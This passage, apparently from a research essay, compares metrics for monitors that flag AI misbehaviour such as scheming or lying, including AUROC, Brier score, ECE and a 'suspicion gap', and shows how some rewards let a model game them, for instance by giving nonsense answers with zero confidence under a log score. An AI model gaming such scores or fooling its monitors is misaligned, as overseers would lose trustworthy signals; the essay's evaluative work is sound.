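The detection rate at a threshold of 0.5 has a similar weakness. One of the probes that Moustafa and colleagues tested caught 100% of the lies that a model told when instructed to convince the user of something false about itself, but its AUROC on the same test was only 0.54. A monitor that catches every lie at a false-alarm rate f has an AUROC of at least 1 − f, so this probe must have flagged at least 45% of the truthful replies. On another test, two probes had the same AUROC of 0.64, but one caught 96% of the lies and the other 39%. A third had an AUROC of 0.62 and caught none. These detection rates mostly reflect where each probe's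 scores fell relative to 0.5.

Moustafa and colleagues asked how well a model's activations separate lies from truth, and AUROC is a sensible metric for that question. They note that a deployed detector would need strict limits on false alarms, which they leave to future work.

*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* planned to change metrics after its researchers heard that AI developers need very low false-alarm rates. Its best monitor had an AUROC of 99.3% on the training data and 93.9% on a different kind of task. The new metrics would be the detection rate at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and log-AUROC, the area under the ROC curve when the false-alarm axis is logarithmic and starts at 0.01%.

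That change could reverse a choice between monitors. In the running example, the screening monitor recognises only the harmless-looking group A, and the red-flag monitor recognises only group C. The screening monitor has the higher AUROC, 0.91 against 0.77, but the red-flag monitor has the higher log-AUROC, 0.43 against 0.34 (scaled so that a perfect monitor gets 1). The red-flag monitor is the better choice for a team that considers a miss as bad as 10 reviews, but the screening monitor is better for a team that considers a miss as bad as 50.

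### A field that reports the Brier score

Research on agent reliability shows that a different practice is possible. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on general research tasks (the GAIA benchmark) and customer service tasks (τ-bench). After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Their overall measure of predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, which they chose because it is proper and reflects both calibration and discrimination.

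They also report calibration and discrimination separately, and the two have changed differently. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse at telling their successes from their failures. Calibration scores alone would have shown only improvement.

The combined predictability score from Rabanser and colleagues is flawed as a comparison between agents because it depends partly on how often each agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence gets 0.75, while an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% gets 0.91. Neither agent's reports distinguish its successes from its failures, so the difference in score comes entirely from accuracy, which Rabanser and colleagues wanted to keep out of their reliability metrics. A Brier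 skill score that uses each agent's own success rate as the reference would remove this effect. The problem doesn't arise when comparing monitors that all score the same transcripts.

### The suspicion gap

The metric in *Paranoid Monitors* is more troublesome than AUROC, because it actively favours exaggeration. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues call it the suspicion gap:

gap = average score of misbehaving transcripts − average score of innocent transcripts.

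They chose the gap because they had found monitors that rated everything in long transcripts as suspicious. They argue that AUROC doesn't capture this fault, whereas the gap penalises both high scores for transcripts without misbehaviour and low scores for transcripts with it.

To see which reports the gap rewards, take a transcript with true probability p and score r, in a test with base rate π. If it contains misbehaviour, it raises the first average in proportion to r/π. If not, it raises the second in proportion to r/(1 − π). Its expected contribution to the gap is therefore proportional to

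r × [p/π − (1 − p)/(1 − π)] = r × (p − π) / (π(1 − π)).

The score r only multiplies a number the monitor can't change. That number is positive when p is above the base rate, so the best report is the highest score on the scale when p is above the base rate and the lowest when p is below it. The true probability is the best report only if it is 0 or 1.

The table adds two monitors to the running example. The all-or-nothing monitor follows this strategy, giving 0 to group A and 1 to groups B and C. The nervous monitor adds 0.4 to every honest score.

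| Monitor | Suspicion gap (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.31 | 0.007 |
| Nervous | 0.31 | 0.167 |
| Inflated | 0.68 | 0.068 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.82 | 0.092 |

The honest monitor ties for last by this metric. The best-scoring strategy reports a 4% risk and a 55% risk both as certainties, so reviewers could no longer tell which to read first.

The gap can also miss the fault it was meant to detect. If a nervous monitor becomes more suspicious of all transcripts by the same amount, both averages rise equally and the gap stays the same. On a scale from 1 to 5, averages of 2.5 and 1 give a gap of 1.5, and so do averages of 5 and 3.5.

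For calibrated monitors, the gap equals the Brier skill score, which is why the honest monitor has 0.31 on both. The gap could therefore serve as a summary after recalibration, when nobody can raise it by stretching the scores.

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues used the gap to test a two-stage monitor, which first extracts the relevant facts from the transcript into a short ledger and then scores the ledger. In transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, an ordinary monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap close to zero, and the ledger raised it above 1.5 for most kinds of violation. This is good evidence that the scores separate the two classes better. However, some of the gain may come from the prompts, because the first stage had a separate prompt for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor had one general prompt.

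Yang, Muhamed and colleagues also write that the ledger "restores calibration". The gap can't establish this, since it would be just as large if every score were a point too high.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Researchers who train language models to answer questions have compared the effects of different rewards directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. They call the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With a equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

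a − (q − a)².

The obvious worry is that the model will give deliberately wrong answers with a confidence of 0, since those are perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of success. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

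The log score breaks the second half of this argument. With q = p, the expected reward becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer plus the log score of its stated confidence. If it reports its confidence honestly, its expected total is 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong and 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right. Whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model scores higher by writing nonsense and reporting a confidence of 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as sidestepping the accuracy requirement. Giving correctness more weight shrinks the problem but can't remove it, because near p = 0 the log penalty for uncertainty rises faster than any fixed multiple of p. A bounded score avoids the problem if correctness has enough weight.

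A monitor that only gives a probability of misbehaviour has no such loophole. Its output can't change whether the transcript contains misbehaviour, so the log score is safe for it in this respect. The loophole would return if the monitor also had to name the kind of misbehaviour and was rewarded for naming it correctly, because it could name a kind that was clearly absent and report a confidence of 0.

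Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have to answer without enough evidence. The model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of the test questions correctly, against 63.0% for the model trained on correctness alone. The table compares several ways of getting a confidence estimate.

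| Source of the confidence | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness reward, probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The first row gives the expected scores for a model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer. It would be wrong 37% of the time, so its Brier score and ECE would both be 0.37, and its AUROC would be 0.50.

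A developer choosing by AUROC would pick the method in the second row, which has almost the worst calibration in the table. That can still be a reasonable choice if the developer has labelled data for recalibration, because its scores contain the most information about which answers are right.

ECE, on the other hand, makes RLCR look more successful than it is. A model that reported 62% for every answer would have an ECE near 0 and a Brier score of 0.235. It would achieve more than four fifths of the improvement in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The linear probe did no better than a constant 62%. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 is the evidence that it also learned something about individual answers.

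RLCR's average ECE on six other sets of questions was 0.21, against 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone. The reward still helped, but good calibration on familiar questions did not fully carry over to new ones. Damani and colleagues also trained separate classifiers with two proper scores, cross-entropy and squared error. Moving to new questions changed ECE much more than switching between the two scores did. On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.07 for cross-entropy and 0.09 for squared error, while on the other question sets it was 0.24 and 0.33.

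### From answers to monitors

All these results concern a model's confidence in its own answers, so applying them to misbehaviour monitors is an inference. Decision models are a little closer to monitors, because they choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) trained one on a mixture of the Brier score and cross-entropy, because users need to set thresholds on its output.

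*SanSi* (2026) used reinforcement learning with a simple reward. The model samples an option and earns 1 if the option is correct and 0 if not, minus the probability it gave that option. If "yes" is correct 70% of the time and the model gives it 90%, sampling "yes" earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, and sampling "no" earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Training therefore shifts probability from "yes" to "no" until "yes" is at 70%, where both options earn 0 on average. Without the subtraction, "yes" would earn more on average, whatever its probability, and training would push it to 100%. In three training runs, this reward gave an ECE of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for supervised training, at similar accuracy.

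Such a reward is harder to use when misbehaviour is rare. At a base rate of 1%, the honest monitor's expected Brier reward is only 0.0031 higher per transcript than the constant monitor's, so chance could easily hide the difference during training. In a balanced set, a monitor with the right probabilities for that set has a Brier score of 0.078, against 0.25 for always answering 0.5, a difference more than fifty times as large. A developer could therefore train on balanced data and apply the base-rate correction afterwards.

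### How the question changes the score

Developers who don't train a monitor still have to decide how to ask it for a number. The studies above used three different numerical scales. Experiments with language models that grade answers suggest that 4 out of 5 doesn't mean the same as 80 out of 100.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen scales, changing only the range of numbers in the prompt. They converted all grades to a range from 0 to 100 and compared them with the grades for the same answers on the 0 to 5 scale. On the other twelve scales, 14.2% of grades differed by more than 10 points. Grades were more sensitive to the scale on tasks that called for judgement than on tasks with a definite answer.

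Much of the trouble came from the model's tendency to pick round numbers. On the scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top mark in 78.9% of cases. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. Converted to a 100-point scale, 7.0 is worth only 80 points, so many answers lost a fifth of their marks because the top of the scale was not a round number.

On a set of mathematics problems, an instruction to give an excellent answer the maximum grade reduced the share of grades that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

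AUROC is a poor predictor of this instability. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B had almost the same AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones, 0.913 and 0.916. But when Kim and colleagues changed the scale to run from 0.74 to 1.48, 22.7% of GPT-5-mini's grades moved by more than 10 points, compared with 51.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six language models with twelve people on 150 items. The models' average grades agreed best with the people's on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on a scale from 0 to 10. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the difference didn't come from having fewer grades to choose from. The best scale varied with the task, so the result doesn't justify using 0 to 5 for every monitor. The narrower lesson for monitoring teams is that a threshold chosen on one scale may not work on another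 and needs retesting whenever the prompt changes.

Monitors that favour certain scores also produce ties, which do the most harm when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose a monitor scores transcripts in whole numbers from 1 to 10, and gives the top score to 70% of misbehaving transcripts and 2% of innocent ones. It can detect 70% of misbehaving transcripts if the false-alarm limit is 2%, but none if the limit is 1%, because flagging every transcript that scored 10 would exceed the limit and no higher threshold is available. Flagging a random half of the tied transcripts would catch 35%. The monitors in MALT, METR's labelled set of transcripts, mostly gave 0 or 10, so such ties are a realistic concern.

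A team that wants to measure detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore needs a finer score, or a top mark that the monitor gives to at most one innocent transcript in a thousand. Allowing more digits may not be enough if the model keeps giving the same few numbers. The team could instead average the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, or ask the model several times and average its answers. Neither average is automatically calibrated, but both can separate transcripts that would otherwise tie.

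### Shown effects and plausible ones

The effects of a metric are best documented when it serves as a training signal. Using the same starting model and the same questions, Damani and colleagues found that a model rewarded for calibration stated far more accurate confidences than one rewarded only for correct answers. The evidence is weaker for detection at a low false-alarm rate. After training focused on low false-alarm rates, Gao's refusal monitor had a lower AUROC but a higher detection rate at one setting.

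The effect of choosing among finished monitors is harder to establish. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* chooses by AUROC, which ignores calibration but doesn't generally favour exaggerated scores. Choosing by the suspicion gap would favour them, because when two monitors have the same information, the one with more extreme scores usually has the larger gap. But Yang, Muhamed and colleagues used the gap to evaluate their monitors, and there is no sign that they tuned the scores to increase it.

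Agents' calibration has improved more than their discrimination, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers have been deliberately optimising calibration. That would fit the idea that developers improve what they measure, but calibration may also simply be easier to improve, as it is for monitors.

A team could test fairly easily whether the choice of metric matters. It could take a dozen candidate monitors, select one by AUROC, one by the suspicion gap and one by the log score, and compare the three on new transcripts with a realistic base rate. If the same candidate came first on all three metrics, the choice would matter little for that set of monitors. The team should also repeat the test after recalibrating each candidate on separate data, since a proper score might otherwise reject a monitor that distinguishes misbehaviour very well but has miscalibrated probabilities that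 are easy to correct.

None of these effects requires a monitor to work out its metric and adjust its scores on purpose, which remains the most speculative possibility.

### When reviewers have a fixed quota

Some teams have good reason to use a ranking metric. The monitor prompt in *Back to Basics* (2026) contains the words "only the top 1% of most suspicious scores will be audited". Under such a rule, only the order of the scores affects which transcripts people read.

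For a quota of K reviews, Flores and colleagues recommend counting how many of the K reviewed transcripts contain misbehaviour. Dividing that count by K gives the precision, and dividing it by the total number of transcripts that contain misbehaviour gives the detection rate. On one test set with one quota, both divisors are fixed, so the two metrics rank monitors in the same order. Net benefit gives the same order, because each extra case found means one fewer wasted review.

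The table shows how many of the running example's 100 cases reviewers would find under each of two quotas if they broke ties at random.

| Monitor | Found in 100 reviews | Found in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 55 | 91 |
| Inflated | 55 | 91 |
| Red-flag | 55 | 59 |
| Screening | 9 | 91 |
| Constant | 1 | 10 |

The inflated monitor is as good as the honest one for this team, and a proper score would penalise it for a fault that does the team no harm. But the test has to use the same quota as the team, because the red-flag monitor is excellent for a team that can read 100 transcripts and poor for one that can read 1,000, while the opposite is true of the screening monitor.

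If the quota varies, an average over the quotas a team might really have is more useful than AUROC, which Flores and colleagues suggest for this case. For quotas spread evenly from 100 to 1,000, reviewers would find on average 73 cases with the honest monitor, 57 with the red-flag monitor and 50 with the screening monitor. AUROC ranks the screening monitor above the red-flag monitor because it averages over all possible quotas, with most of its weight on quotas of several thousand.

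*Back to Basics* also prompts the monitor to give well-calibrated scores and to avoid giving moderate scores to everything. "Calibrated" here seems to mean neither paranoid nor too trusting, rather than matching the observed frequencies. With a fixed quota, the second instruction could backfire. If it leads the monitor to give its top score to 300 transcripts out of 10,000, and the quota covers only a third of them, then which ones people read is a matter of chance.

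Even a team with a fixed quota needs true probabilities to judge whether the quota is large enough. After 100 reviews in the running example, the honest monitor's scores for the unread transcripts add up to 45 expected cases. The next 900 transcripts score 0.04 each, so finding one more case would take about 25 reviews. A manager can decide whether that is worth the money. The inflated monitor's scores add up to 1,530 expected cases among the unread transcripts, so a manager who believed them would hire reviewers to look for misbehaviour that mostly isn't there.
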